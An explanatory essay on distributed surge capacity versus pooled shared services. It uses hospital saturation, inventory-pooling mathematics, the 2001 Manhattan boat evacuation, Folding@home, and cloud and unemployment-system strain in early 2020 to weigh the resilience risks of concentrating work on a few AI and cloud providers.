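# Shared AI services and the loss of distributed surge capacity

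## Surge capacity and the effect of pooling it

Surge capacity is the extra work a system can take on for a limited time when demand jumps or part of the system fails. A hospital's surge capacity comes from empty beds and from nurses who can stay for a second shift. Much of a society's surge capacity has never appeared in any emergency plan. Households, shops, clinics and firms keep tools, staff, stock or time that they do not need on an ordinary day, and in a crisis they can use this slack without waiting for a central supplier. Distributed surge capacity is surge capacity that many owners hold separately in this way.

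Over the past two decades, many organisations have replaced their own machines with cloud services, which are computers that a provider runs in its own data centres and rents out over the internet. More recently, they have begun to use a small number of AI models, most of which run on the same clouds, for work that staff or separate software used to do. People still disagree about whether this leaves a society better or worse equipped for a crisis.

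One view is that shared services remove spare capacity. A firm that rents its computing gets rid of its server room, and a firm that automates its help desk lets the staff go. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies that replace experienced people with AI may keep up their output while losing the capacity to recover when something breaks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British finance, makes a similar argument about suppliers. When a whole sector builds its services on the same few models, it acquires a dependency that no single firm can see on its own or fix with its own controls. Each firm's decision may still be sensible on its own. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified the same concentration as a way AI could threaten the financial system as a whole.

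The other answer is that a shared pool is itself a reserve, and a larger and cheaper one. Pooling means serving many users from one stock of capacity instead of separate stocks. If a hundred owners each hold their own spare capacity and one runs short, the other ninety-nine stocks are usually no help. A shared supplier can send all of its spare capacity to whoever needs it that day. Operations researchers have been able to calculate the savings from pooling since the 1970s.

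### A hospital without a free bed

The effect of slack is easiest to see where it has just run out. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes one such episode at a large hospital in an American city. Near the end of a routine operation on patient A, a nurse rang the recovery room to say that A was on the way, but the recovery room was full. One of its places held patient B, who should have gone straight from surgery to intensive care, but intensive care had no free bed. The bed there held patient C, who was well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed that C needed held patient D, who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The operating theatre therefore could not be cleared until D's relative arrived.

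On most days, hospital units have their own staff and a degree of independence, and if intensive care is full, the emergency room or the recovery room can look after a critically ill patient for a while. Engineers call this loosely coupled, because slack between the parts limits how much trouble in one affects the others. When every unit is full, the units become tightly coupled, and a small delay in one determines what happens in the others. Cook and Rasmussen take their title from nuclear engineers' slang for a boiler that "goes solid", or fills completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it holds both steam and water, but once it goes solid its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes hard to control.

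The hospital stayed full for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators paired each patient coming out of surgery with one they expected to discharge at about the same hour, and senior managers joined in decisions about single beds. In another case, surgeons had begun starting operations before a bed was free, expecting one to open up. They had to call off one operation after the patient was already under anaesthetic, because another patient had got worse and could no longer leave intensive care.

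Cook and Rasmussen attribute the loss of buffers to efficiency. Better management methods and information systems let hospitals run fuller, and a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, which may well improve its finances. They also regard information technology itself as a strong form of coupling. Their evidence is a few cases and a model, with no count of accidents. They say that going solid makes accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from, but does not itself cause them.

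In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, describes this pattern in more general terms. He calls a system saturated when responding to present demands has used up its room for manoeuvre, and brittle if its performance then collapses. The opposite of brittleness is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond normal limits by bringing in new resources, methods and priorities when a surprise arrives. His standard example is an emergency room that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty accident. The term combines "graceful degradation" and "software extensibility", according to the blog post *Resilience* (Surfing Complexity, 2025).

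Woods holds that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge of them believe, because staff quietly fill the gaps. Managers under pressure to produce more can then cut the resources that staff were using to fill them. He also describes groups that work at cross-purposes, each adapting sensibly for itself and making things worse for the whole. The same thing can happen in any hospital that has gone solid, where, Cook and Rasmussen write, a doctor or nurse may keep a patient who could move to a ward in an intensive-care bed, to save it for a surgical patient later. Separate reserves generally have this weakness, because their owners can hide them and may hold on to them while a neighbour goes without.

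### What pooling saves

The standard result comes from *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (Eppen, 1979). A newsboy has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one, and loses money on every unsold copy and every customer turned away. Eppen extended this problem to a firm with many locations and found that a single central stock costs less to run than separate stocks. The saving depends on the correlation between the locations' demands. If the demands are identical in size and uncorrelated, the cost of the central stock grows only with the square root of the number of locations.

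The reason lies in how fluctuations add up. Let *n* be the number of users and *s* the standard deviation of each user's demand, which is roughly how far a typical day strays from the average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two users' demands: 0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they rise and fall in step. The variance of total demand is the sum of *n* individual variances, each equal to *s*², and of *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of users, each equal to *rs*². The standard deviation of pooled demand is the square root of that sum:

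*s*√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

Corbett and Rajaram (2003), in *Aggregation of Uncertainty and Multivariate Dependence*, give the cost of a pooled stock as this expression times a constant, which depends on the costs of holding a spare unit and of running short. They also show that Eppen's central point, that pooling is worth less the more strongly demands move together, still holds when demand does not follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve.

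When *r* is 0, the expression reduces to *s*√*n*, so a hundred users together need only ten times the buffer of one. When *r* is 1, it becomes *ns*, and pooling saves nothing. For values in between, the expression approaches *ns*√*r* as the pool grows, which limits the saving. At a correlation of 0.5, the pool needs at least 71% of the buffer its users would hold separately, however many users it has.

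Suppose 100 organisations each have normally distributed demand for some resource, such as beds, servers or help-desk staff, with a mean of 10 units a day and a standard deviation of 3. The 99% point of the normal curve is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so to meet demand on 99% of days each organisation needs 10 + 2.33 × 3 = 16.99 units, or 1,699 across all 100. If they pool their capacity and their demands are independent, total demand has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 3 × √100 = 30. The pool then needs 1,000 + 2.33 × 30, or about 1,070 units, for the same 99% cover. Pooling therefore cuts the spare capacity held above average demand from 699 units to 70.

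Cloud companies pool capacity at scale. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketplace where Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, offers customers thousands of AI models. Alibaba had been setting aside GPUs, the specialised chips that run such models, for each model separately. In a workload of 779 models, about 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests and tied up 17.7% of some 30,000 GPUs. The new system lets several models share a GPU and can switch models between one word-fragment of an answer and the next, so a request for one model need not wait for another to finish. For the 47 models that Alibaba moved over, the number of GPUs fell from 1,192 to 213. Average GPU use rose from 13–34% to 48%, and the service met its response-time targets throughout 70 hours of monitoring.

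Alibaba keeps more chips in that pool than the minimum, to handle peaks and faults. Still, 70 hours of ordinary traffic is a fair test only of Eppen's case of unrelated demands, and it doesn't show how the pool would perform in a crisis. The company can also put the 979 freed chips to other work, after which they are no longer a reserve for these 47 models.

### When demand rises everywhere at once

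In a disaster, many people need the same thing on the same day. Such correlated demand violates the assumption of independence used to size the small pool. Suppose a crisis raises the correlation among the 100 organisations to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The standard deviation of pooled demand rises from 30 to 213, and the pool of 1,070 units falls short 37% of the time. If average demand also rises from 10 to 13 units per organisation, the pool falls short 86% of the time.

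The table shows the chance of running short on a given day under three arrangements: separate stocks, a pool reduced by the units that pooling saves, and a pool with every unit its members held.

| Conditions | Each separate holder (16.99 units; 1,699 in all) | Pool of 1,070 | Pool of 1,699 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: mean 10, correlation 0 | 1% | 1% | practically nil |
| Mean 10, correlation 0.5 | 1% | 37% | 0.05% |
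| Mean 13, correlation 0.5 | 9% | 86% | 3% |

These probabilities understate the gap because shortages also differ in size. In the worst row, the pool of 1,070 leaves on average about 245 of 1,300 units of demand unmet, nearly a fifth. The separate holders together leave about 13 units unmet, and the pool of 1,699 leaves two or three.

The small pool does so badly because a general rise in demand does not average out. If every organisation needs 3 more units, a single organisation faces a rise of one standard deviation and has 2.33 standard deviations of spare capacity. The pool faces a rise of 300 units and has only 70 spare.

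The pooled stock in the right-hand column never does worse than the separate stocks, whatever numbers are chosen and whether or not demand follows a normal curve. If total demand exceeds the total stock, at least one organisation's demand must exceed its own share, so on any day when the pool runs short, at least one organisation would also have run short with separate stocks. The pool's shortage is also never larger than the combined shortage of the separate stocks. The proof assumes that capacity can reach any user without delay or loss, which is roughly true of computing while the network is up and much less true of hospital beds.

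The result is different when a crisis hits only some of the users. If a flood doubled demand at ten of the 100 organisations, to 20 units each, while the rest carried on as usual with unrelated demands, each of the ten would run short 84% of the time if it relied on its own 16.99 units. A pool of 1,699 units would practically never run short. A pool of 1,070 would also run short 84% of the time, but with over a third fewer units in total than the organisations would hold separately. More generally, with unrelated demands and equal surges, the small pool runs short less often than an affected organisation with its own capacity as long as the surge reaches fewer than √*n* of the pool's *n* users. So a good part of the dispute about shared services depends on who else is in the pool. A provider with customers in many countries and trades can get through one city's emergency with very little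 spare capacity, but not an emergency that hits all its customers.

Assuming normal demand is also optimistic, because it makes extreme days very rare. Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, studied a family of distributions in which extremes are more common. They found that pooling *n* independent users cuts the required buffer by a factor of *n*^((α−1)/α) instead of √*n*, where α lies between 1 and 2 and a lower value means more frequent extremes. They estimated α at about 1.38 for a year's sales of 626 sneakers at a North American retailer. With 100 users, that gives a factor of about 3.5, compared with 10 under normal demand. I would not apply that exponent to emergency calls or chatbot traffic, which are very different from shoe sales, but the direction of the error is clear enough. An operator who sizes a pool by the normal formula will have too little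 capacity if extremes are more frequent than the formula assumes, even when no crisis raises users' demand at the same time.

The safest arrangement in the table, the pool of 1,699 units, is also the one an operator has least reason to keep. On an ordinary day about 700 of its units are idle, when 70 would be enough to meet the same 99% promise, and that saving is usually the reason for pooling. Cook and Rasmussen quote a "law of stretched systems", which holds that "every system always operates at its capacity" because people use each improvement to do more with the same means. Operators don't have to cut the reserve, and sizing rules or contracts could require a larger one. Without such requirements, the worry about lost slack is well founded, and it should focus on the cut in total capacity.

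### When the pool itself fails

A shared reserve is therefore no worse than separate ones unless its owner cuts the total too far or a single fault can disable all of it. The formula leaves out the second possibility because it treats the 1,070 or 1,699 units as always available.

In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several services at once. Suppose that any supplier, in-house or shared, is out of action one day in 100. With 100 in-house suppliers whose faults are unrelated, about one organisation is down on a typical day, and the other 99 carry on and may be able to help. With one shared supplier, all 100 are down together on three or four days a year. The average loss of service is the same, but during a shared outage none of the organisations has capacity to lend to the others.

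A large supplier may be much more reliable than a hundred small server rooms. If it fails one day in 1,000 and each server room fails one day in 100, its users lose a tenth as much service. Woods notes that operators of critical digital infrastructure have learned to accept small failures, even at important times, and to study each one closely afterwards, which few small organisations would have the resources to do. Whether the greater reliability is worth the risk of all users losing service at once depends on the harm a simultaneous loss does. A hundred hospitals losing their records on the same day is an emergency, while a hundred shops each closing for a day at different times is a nuisance, even if the hospitals lose fewer days in total.

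A shared AI service can fail many users at once without going down. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) points out that a shared model can give the same misleading recommendation to many members of a team, and that a workflow may have dropped its independent checks after a long run of good performance. *The AI Resilience Gap* adds systematic bias and exploited security holes as other shared faults, and compares the result to a crop monoculture, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest. These faults are harder to notice than an outage because the service still appears to work.

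Cloud providers guard against failures by dividing their networks into regions, which are geographic areas, and each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres meant to back each other up. Failover, the switch to a backup service when the first one fails, works only if the backup does not share the cause of the failure and has room for the extra load. If two services can each handle 100 units of work and each carry 60, the failure of one leaves the other with 120. If the second then fails too, that is a cascade, in which a failure in one service causes failure in another that depends on it or receives its load. A similar chain formed in the solid hospital, where each full unit passed its problem to the next.

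Besides failover, an organization can keep a fallback, which is any other way of doing the work when a service is gone, including by hand. It might be a paper form, a phone call, an older program on a local machine, or a member of staff who still knows the job. A fallback that does not run through the shared service avoids the common-mode failure, which no amount of spare capacity inside the pool can do. It is also slack, because somebody has to pay for it and practise it while the shared service is working, and a firm that moved to the service to save money always has a reason to drop it.

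## Private boats in 2001 and home computers in 2020

A fallback can also exist by accident, because people own the equipment for some other purpose. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001, the subway stopped and the bridges and tunnels closed to traffic, which left a very large crowd in Lower Manhattan between the smoke and the harbour. Boats carried several hundred thousand people away in nine or ten hours without a plan. In the spring of 2020, the owners of more than a million computers and other devices lent them to a project studying the new coronavirus.

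### The evacuation of Lower Manhattan

Ferries carried only about 10% of commuters to Lower Manhattan, according to Bay Crossings. Most of the rest came by subway or by PATH, the rail line from New Jersey, whose terminal was under the towers. The attack was a common-mode failure for nearly all rail and road transport, but boats did not depend on rails or roads.

Nobody knows exactly how many people left by water. An excerpt from *American Dunkirk*, by the disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, published in Power & Motoryacht (2021), gives a range from 300,000 (the South Street Seaport Museum's figure) to 500,000 (the Coast Guard's). Later accounts omit an early Coast Guard estimate of about a million, which appears in Professional Mariner's *A shining light in our darkest hour*. Mulvaney, writing for History.com, counts about 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels.

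The first boats arrived before anyone called for them. NY Waterway, the port's largest private ferry company, was running its morning commuter service when its crews began taking people off Manhattan. The company's president told Professional Mariner that no central authority was coordinating anything yet, "so we just went ahead and did it". After the first tower fell, the Coast Guard's traffic centre on Staten Island radioed for any available vessel. The best-known call, for "all available boats", went out at 10:45. Mulvaney writes that boats had been at work for close to two hours by then. Many crews were under way before that call, and others told Kendra and Wachtendorf that they heard about it only much later.

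The Coast Guard's main contribution was keeping the boats out of each other's way. Lieutenant Michael Day borrowed a 200-foot boat from the harbour pilots, who guide ships into port, and directed traffic from it with their help. In a 2002 interview for the U.S. Coast Guard's *Attack on America* oral history, Day said that no evacuation plan existed. He took along the guidebook for OpSail 2000, a gathering of tall ships, because it listed evacuation points, helipads and places for ambulances to wait. He put Coast Guard staff on the main piers, held the tugs in a waiting area off Governors Island and called them in one or two at a time. At first his boats crisscrossed the harbour while he talked to them non-stop by radio. Day told Murray (2026), in *Retired Adm. Mike Day on 9/11*, that the operation settled down when his chief petty officer suggested giving each boat one fixed route.

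Kendra and Wachtendorf, in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, describe the early evacuation as self-organised and stress who had the authority to decide. A certificate normally fixes how many passengers a vessel may carry, but that day the Coast Guard let its inspectors on the piers decide when a boat could exceed that limit. Someone standing beside the boat was best placed to avoid both overloading it and leaving behind people it could have taken.

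The crews also had a lot in common. Kendra told the University of Delaware that they were effective because they knew each other, the harbour and their vessels. Tug captains worked with the pilots every day, and Day said that all the captains who responded held Coast Guard licences. The task helped too, because each trip across the river was short and self-contained, so a boat could join or drop out without disrupting the others.

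Many boats were free because the disaster that created the need for them had also stopped their ordinary business. The commuter ferries had no more passengers to bring in. Circle Line cancelled its sightseeing cruises and offered free crossings to New Jersey. VIP Cruises, which owned four dinner boats for 150 to 600 passengers each, fed rescue workers with the food it had bought for that day's trips. The tug company Reinauer had four tugs at its dock and expected work in the port to stop. In terms of the pooling formula, the owners' demand fell as the public's rose. By contrast, a hospital in an epidemic needs its spare beds most when its neighbours ask for them.

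A few owners had most of the carrying capacity. The passenger figures in the table come from HuffPost, WorkBoat and Smithsonian Magazine, and many are the operators' own estimates. Pat Smith of NY Waterway told WorkBoat that nobody was counting for the first hour or two.

| Operator | Ordinary use | Boats | People carried | Per boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NY Waterway | Commuter ferries | 22 | 160,000 | 7,300 |
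| Staten Island Ferry | City-run commuter ferries | up to 7 | over 50,000 | about 7,000 |
| Circle Line | Sightseeing | 5 or 6 | 30,000 | 5,000–6,000 |
| Spirit Cruises | Dinner cruises | 3 | 8,000 | 2,700 |
| Fox Navigation | Commuter ferries | 2 | 1,300 | 650 |
| *Chelsea Screamer* | Charter trips | 1 | 150 | 150 |

The first three fleets, with about 35 boats, carried some 240,000 people, which is between about half and four-fifths of the total, depending on which credible estimate is used. The city owned one of the three fleets. The small boats still mattered because they could carry divers, wrenches, drinking water and fuel to places where a large ferry was no use.

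Coordination failed in several places. People queued for up to three hours in midtown, while two tour boats with room for 1,834 passengers sat at the southern tip of the island until early evening. The Fire Department had asked their owner to hold them for injured people, but none came. The Coast Guard had closed the harbour within minutes of the second crash, and Day said it could not enforce the order. Local crews went anyway, but a Fire Island ferry operator told Fire Island News (2026) that his company wanted to help but stayed away because of the closure. One dinner boat, short of crew, left the dock with the help of two foreign tourists who had never worked on a boat.

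Landing places were scarce as well. Freight had left Manhattan's waterfront decades earlier, and ornamental fencing had replaced much of the old dockside, so ferries pushed their bows against the seawall and passengers climbed over the railings. The Metropolitan Waterfront Alliance's *Maximizing Ferries in New York City's Emergency Management Planning* (2013) still reported a shortage of landings and vessels for emergencies. It also cites a survey in which nearly 17% of people who fled the attack said they had used a ferry, more than said they had used buses or subways.

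Most of the evidence comes from people who took part in a success and are proud of it. Day recalled three deaths, all from heart attacks, and he told Murray that his decisions could have looked very different if a boat had capsized. The weather was also clear, and the boats could not have done the same in a storm.

### Folding@home

Folding@home, founded in 2000, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At that time, simulating even a small protein folding could have taken one computer thousands of years. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers divide the problem into short, independent simulations called work units. A volunteer's computer downloads a unit, works on it for anything from tens of minutes to a few days, and contacts the project's servers again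 only to return the result.

The researchers then sort the shapes from all the runs into a few thousand groups and count how often the protein passed from one group to another. They use the counts to calculate a table of probabilities, *T*. The list *π* that satisfies *π* = *πT* gives the share of time the protein spends in each group over the long run. Many short runs can therefore reveal a slow change that no single run lasted long enough to show from start to finish.

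The project had about 30,000 active devices when the pandemic began and over a million less than three months later. Zimmerman and colleagues put its peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or roughly a billion billion calculations a second, from about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores. That was five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer, and more than the top 100 supercomputers combined.

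The rate is an estimate, because volunteers are anonymous and switch their machines on and off. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the chips that took part over three days and multiplied by an assumed speed for each, about a third of what a good graphics card from 2014 can do. But they counted in "x86-equivalent" operations, the number that an ordinary PC processor would need for the same work. The paper's figures imply a total of about 0.53 exaFLOPS in operations that the graphics chips themselves perform, which is still more than twice Summit's peak.

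According to the same figures, graphics chips supplied about 94% of the computing, so a person with a gaming PC contributed far more than one with an office laptop. Owners had bought the machines for games, work or study, and a home computer leaves most of its power unused for most of the day. The attack had freed the boats, but this computing capacity had been idle for years before the pandemic gave people a reason to lend it. Zimmerman and colleagues think many volunteers were glad to be able to act when they felt helpless.

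The project simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein movement, while modern studies often cover a few millionths of a second for a single protein. The virus enters cells using its spike protein, which stays closed most of the time. When closed, it hides from antibodies the part that attaches to human cells. The simulations showed the spike opening much further than it does in laboratory images, which explains how some antibodies reach sites that look buried in those images.

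The simulations also revealed more than 50 "cryptic pockets", hollows that open only while a protein is moving and that a drug might fill. Two of them are on the main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. One extends the enzyme's cutting site. The other is where two copies of the enzyme join. The enzyme works only as a pair, so a drug lodged there might stop it working. These pockets were leads for drug designers, and the paper reports no finished treatment. By 2021 other groups were using the data, including COVID Moonshot, an international effort to develop a patent-free drug against the protease.

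Few urgent tasks can be divided up like this. Volunteers' machines never communicate with one another, so they are unsuited to work in which processors must constantly exchange results, as a supercomputer's can. They could not have carried the video calls and school lessons that moved online that spring, which ran on commercial clouds. Zimmerman and colleagues themselves used a commercial cloud, Microsoft's Azure, for the first stage of the spike work. That stage ran in rounds of 22 short simulations, and the results of each round determined where the next one started. Volunteers' computers might have taken days to report back, which would probably have delayed every round. The project also relied on its own servers to hand out work and collect results, so the thousands of people who owned the processors could not have used them together without those servers.

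### PC sales in 2025 and 2026

People rarely buy a boat or a computer with a disaster in mind, so ordinary demand determines how many are available in an emergency. According to the Metropolitan Waterfront Alliance, New York's ferries had almost disappeared by the 1970s and came back as commuters returned to them. When an airliner came down in the Hudson in 2009, NY Waterway had three ferries on their way within minutes. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, ferries were running the next day, while many subway lines stayed shut for a week.

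Personal computer shipments, however, have fallen recently. *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, puts worldwide shipments at 62.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 20.1% from a year earlier. Silva's *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the figure for the same quarter of 2025 as 78.5 million. Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026) reports that this was the worst third-quarter fall IDC has recorded. EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gives a lower count of 57 million, with almost the same percentage fall, and cites an IDC forecast that shipments for the whole of 2026 will be down 11.3%.

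The drop is partly because manufacturers and shops had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price rises and were still selling those machines in the third quarter. Prices rose because of memory chips. IDC attributes the supply shortages and higher prices to the construction of AI data centres, which also need memory. It expects some promotions in the short term but no return to the prices of a year earlier.

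These figures count the new machines that manufacturers ship, but a crisis would draw on the machines people already own. If a PC lasts five years on average, sales at the 2025 rate would keep about 1.6 billion in use, and the shortfall of 15.8 million in one quarter is 1% of that. Even if sales stayed 11.3% lower permanently, owners could keep the same number in use by replacing each PC about eight months later, though the PCs in use would then be older and slower.

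Shipment totals also count a basic office laptop and a gaming desktop as one PC each, although the desktop could contribute as much as dozens of laptops to a project like Folding@home. The number of powerful graphics cards in private hands would be a better measure, but shipment counts don't include it. These data so far show no sign that the private stock has collapsed, but data centres and households now clearly compete for the same chips, which also makes it more expensive to run AI models on one's own hardware. If high prices last, the private reserve could shrink even if nobody decides to replace a home computer with a cloud service.

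## Cloud services in the first weeks of the pandemic

Lockdowns spread from China to Italy and then to much of the world between January and March 2020, so offices, schools and clinics in many countries needed video calls and other online services at about the same time. By the pooling arithmetic, a shared supplier handles such simultaneous demand worst. The shared suppliers still met most of it, which is the best evidence for the view that a cloud is a reserve.

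### How much use grew

Zoom, a video-meeting company that had sold mainly to businesses, had at most about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020. Zoom's *Shareholder Letter* gives an April average of 300 million. These figures count someone who joins three meetings in a day three times, according to a correction in VentureBeat's *Zoom's daily active users jumped from 10 million to over 200 million*.

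Microsoft Teams, a program for workplace chat and meetings, grew from 20 million daily users in November 2019 to 44 million in March and 75 million in April, according to Microsoft. Teams users spent 900 million minutes a day in meetings in mid-March and 2.7 billion on one day at the end of the month. Microsoft also announced that use of its cloud services had risen 775% in places under lockdown, then corrected this to say that the figure applied only to people making Teams calls in Italy over one month.

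By 1 April, 90,000 schools in 20 countries had accepted Zoom's offer of help with remote teaching. St. Luke's, a hospital network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held more than 75,000 patient visits over Teams between mid-March and late April, according to Microsoft's *Update #3* (2020). Within 12 days, Washington State's health department had a shared system running on Microsoft's cloud to track which hospitals were short of ventilators, masks and staff.

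Few of these organisations could have bought and installed the computers in that time. Even Zoom could not, and its chief executive, Eric Yuan, said that the company's own data centres "really couldn't handle the traffic" (Data Center Frontier, *Inside Zoom's Infrastructure*, 2020). Zoom rented servers from Amazon, 5,000 to 6,000 at a time, and later from Oracle. Amazon's *AWS and Zoom Extend Strategic Relationship* (2020) gives a total of tens of thousands of virtual servers, with thousands added in a single day. Oracle says it had Zoom running on its cloud in nine hours.

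Nearly all of these accounts come from companies that sell cloud services, and they leave out most of what went wrong. Zoom, for example, had an outage one Sunday that spring while churches were using it for services. But hundreds of millions of people held meetings every day, so the capacity must have existed.

### Where the capacity came from

Cloud companies call their capacity elastic because a customer can rent more servers within minutes and return them when it no longer needs them. The provider has to supply each extra server from hardware it already has or can obtain.

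Some of the extra capacity came from stock. Microsoft keeps a buffer of running machines in each region for immediate use, and more hardware in warehouses, ready to ship. Google's engineers received the first warnings about Google Meet, its video service, on 17 February, when use in Asia was climbing. *Three months, 30x demand* (Schaevitz, 2020) reports that resources Google already had roughly doubled Meet's capacity. Meet's use eventually grew thirtyfold, so the stock gave Google time but covered only a small part of the rise.

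Teams also had spare capacity in case it lost a whole region. If a service runs in *k* equal regions and must survive the loss of one, the other *k* − 1 have to carry the full load, so it needs a total capacity of *k*/(*k* − 1) times its peak load. With two regions that is twice the peak, and with five it is 1.25 times. Microsoft spread Teams over more regions that spring and so needed less spare capacity in each. This made room for more calls but used up capacity that could have absorbed a later surge. While every region is working, a service with capacity for twice its peak load can absorb a doubling of demand, but one with 1.25 times can absorb a rise of only a quarter.

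Demand from other customers fell, which freed some servers. Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, told investors on 30 April that hospitality and travel companies had cut back "very severely, very quickly", while video meetings, games and remote learning grew, according to Rev's *Amazon (AMZN) Q1 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020). Airbnb, the holiday-rental company, cut its cloud spending by 27%, Amazon's cloud chief said in Computer Weekly's *AWS CEO urges enterprises to do more in the cloud*. Neither executive said how many servers this freed, but it cannot have been enough to offset the rise in demand elsewhere, because Amazon's cloud revenue for the first quarter was still 33% higher than a year earlier.

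The size of the pool probably mattered more. Amazon's cloud business was earning revenue at a rate of $41 billion a year, and an analyst on the same call asked why the surge had not raised its growth rate. This was partly because the quarter included only a few weeks of lockdown. But Zoom had also been a small customer, and even a thirtyfold increase in a small customer's demand can add only modestly to the supplier's total.

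Providers can also interrupt work that can wait. A customer can rent a preemptible server at a low price, accepting that the provider will take it back when it needs the capacity. *INDIGO-DataCloud* (2017), which describes a European research cloud, defines a preemptible server as one that the cloud can shut down when a request for a normal server arrives. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells its unused capacity this way at up to 90% off. *Auto-scaling HTCondor pools using Kubernetes compute resources* (2022) reports that scientists ran low-priority jobs on the unused capacity of a shared research cluster. They got 350,000 hours of GPU time in 2021 without affecting other users, equal to about 40 GPUs running all year. When a job loses its machine, the software restarts it on another one.

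Microsoft also had work of its own that it could postpone. Teams uses most of its capacity in the daytime, so engineers sent background tasks to regions where it was night. They also moved Xbox gaming out of busy data centres in Britain and Asia.

Microsoft and Google changed their services to use fewer computing resources. For two weeks, Teams stopped showing users when someone else was typing, which cut peak traffic by 30% in some parts of the system. Microsoft's engineers rewrote the video-processing code over a weekend and made it ten times more efficient. Google found that one large server process could handle 1.8 times as many requests as four small ones with the same total computing power. It also prepared a switch to lower the default video quality. The technology chief of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, said the company never had to use most of its emergency cuts, according to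 CRN's *Microsoft Azure CTO Mark Russinovich Gets Technical About Pandemic Capacity Fixes*.

### Microsoft's priority rules

Microsoft ran short of capacity in some regions. On 21 March it published an order of priority for new capacity wherever there was not enough. The top priorities were first responders, health and emergency services, critical government infrastructure, and the core functions of Teams for people working from home. Microsoft wrote the list itself and put one of its own products in the same class as the emergency services, though there was a case for including Teams because hospitals were using it to see patients.

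Three days later, customers in Britain and Europe reported that their virtual machines (rented shares of a physical server) would not start. One received an error message about insufficient capacity in the region, according to Petri's *Microsoft Azure European Regions Starting to Hit Capacity Limits*. At the end of March Microsoft named seven regions under strain: two in Europe, and one each in Britain, France, East Asia, India and Brazil. It had limited its free offers and some resources for new subscriptions, and advised customers who could not get what they needed to try another of its 54 regions. By 1 April, Azure's support staff were telling users that free-trial, student and monthly-credit accounts could not get new computing capacity in any region, according to Tech Monitor's *Microsoft Azure capacity crunch* (2020).

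On 23 April Microsoft was lifting the restrictions on new free accounts in several regions. It expected to clear its backlog of requests for larger quotas "over the next few weeks in almost all regions", but gave no date for the rest. The rationing therefore lasted about a month for most of those affected and probably into May for some. Microsoft compiled a worldwide list of life-and-safety customers, monitored their services around the clock and automatically approved their requests for more capacity. The head of RapidDeploy, which supplies software to emergency call centres, said his company had no trouble adding capacity.

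Microsoft said the limits did not affect existing customers, because each account has a quota of services it may use. But a quota caps what a customer may request without reserving machines for them. From 24 to 26 March, many customers in Europe and the UK who used Microsoft's cloud to build and release software faced long delays because virtual machines were scarce. Microsoft called these delays "significant" in its own review, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Confirms March Azure Outage Due to COVID-19 Strains* (2020), although its public update at the end of March had reported no significant disruptions.

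The shortage also gave customers a reason to hoard. Many companies shut down virtual machines overnight to save money, which returns the capacity to the shared pool. Aidan Finn, who writes for Petri, advised them to leave the machines running while resources were tight. This made sense for each customer but left less capacity for everyone else, just as the doctors in the full hospital kept a patient in intensive care to save the bed.

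### Unemployment claims

American unemployment offices faced a rise of similar size and coped far worse. New claims had been a little over 200,000 a week. The US Department of Labor counted about three million in the week to 21 March and about six million the week after, nearly thirty times the usual number. State websites crashed, phone lines jammed, and many people waited weeks or months for their money.

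Old software got most of the blame. On 4 April New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's systems were more than 40 years old. The historian Mar Hicks disputed this in *Built to Last* (2020), writing that New Jersey's newer website for filing claims had failed while the COBOL programs behind it kept working. Florida had replaced its system in 2013, and the new one failed too. The state handed out paper forms and added servers.

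Old software made the delays worse. The economist Michael Navarrete, in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2024), compared states that still used COBOL with states that did not. The share of unemployment claims delayed by more than 70 days rose by at least 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states, but states with modern systems also had long delays.

Staffing seems to have been the longest-lasting constraint on state unemployment offices. Someone may have to check why an applicant left a job, and the former employer can contest the claim. On 27 March Congress also created a new benefit for self-employed people and added $600 a week to existing benefits, so states had to write new rules into their systems before they could pay. The federal government funds the states' administrative costs largely according to workload, so the offices had shrunk after years of low unemployment. New York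 moved its online application to Google's cloud in April, which reduced the strain on the website, but staff still had to phone many applicants to complete their claims.

Hardware was therefore a problem mainly at the start, and states could fix it fairly quickly by adding servers. But a disputed claim has to wait for a trained official however many servers the state rents, whereas a video call doesn't need approval from anyone at Zoom.

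### Whether AI services meet the same conditions

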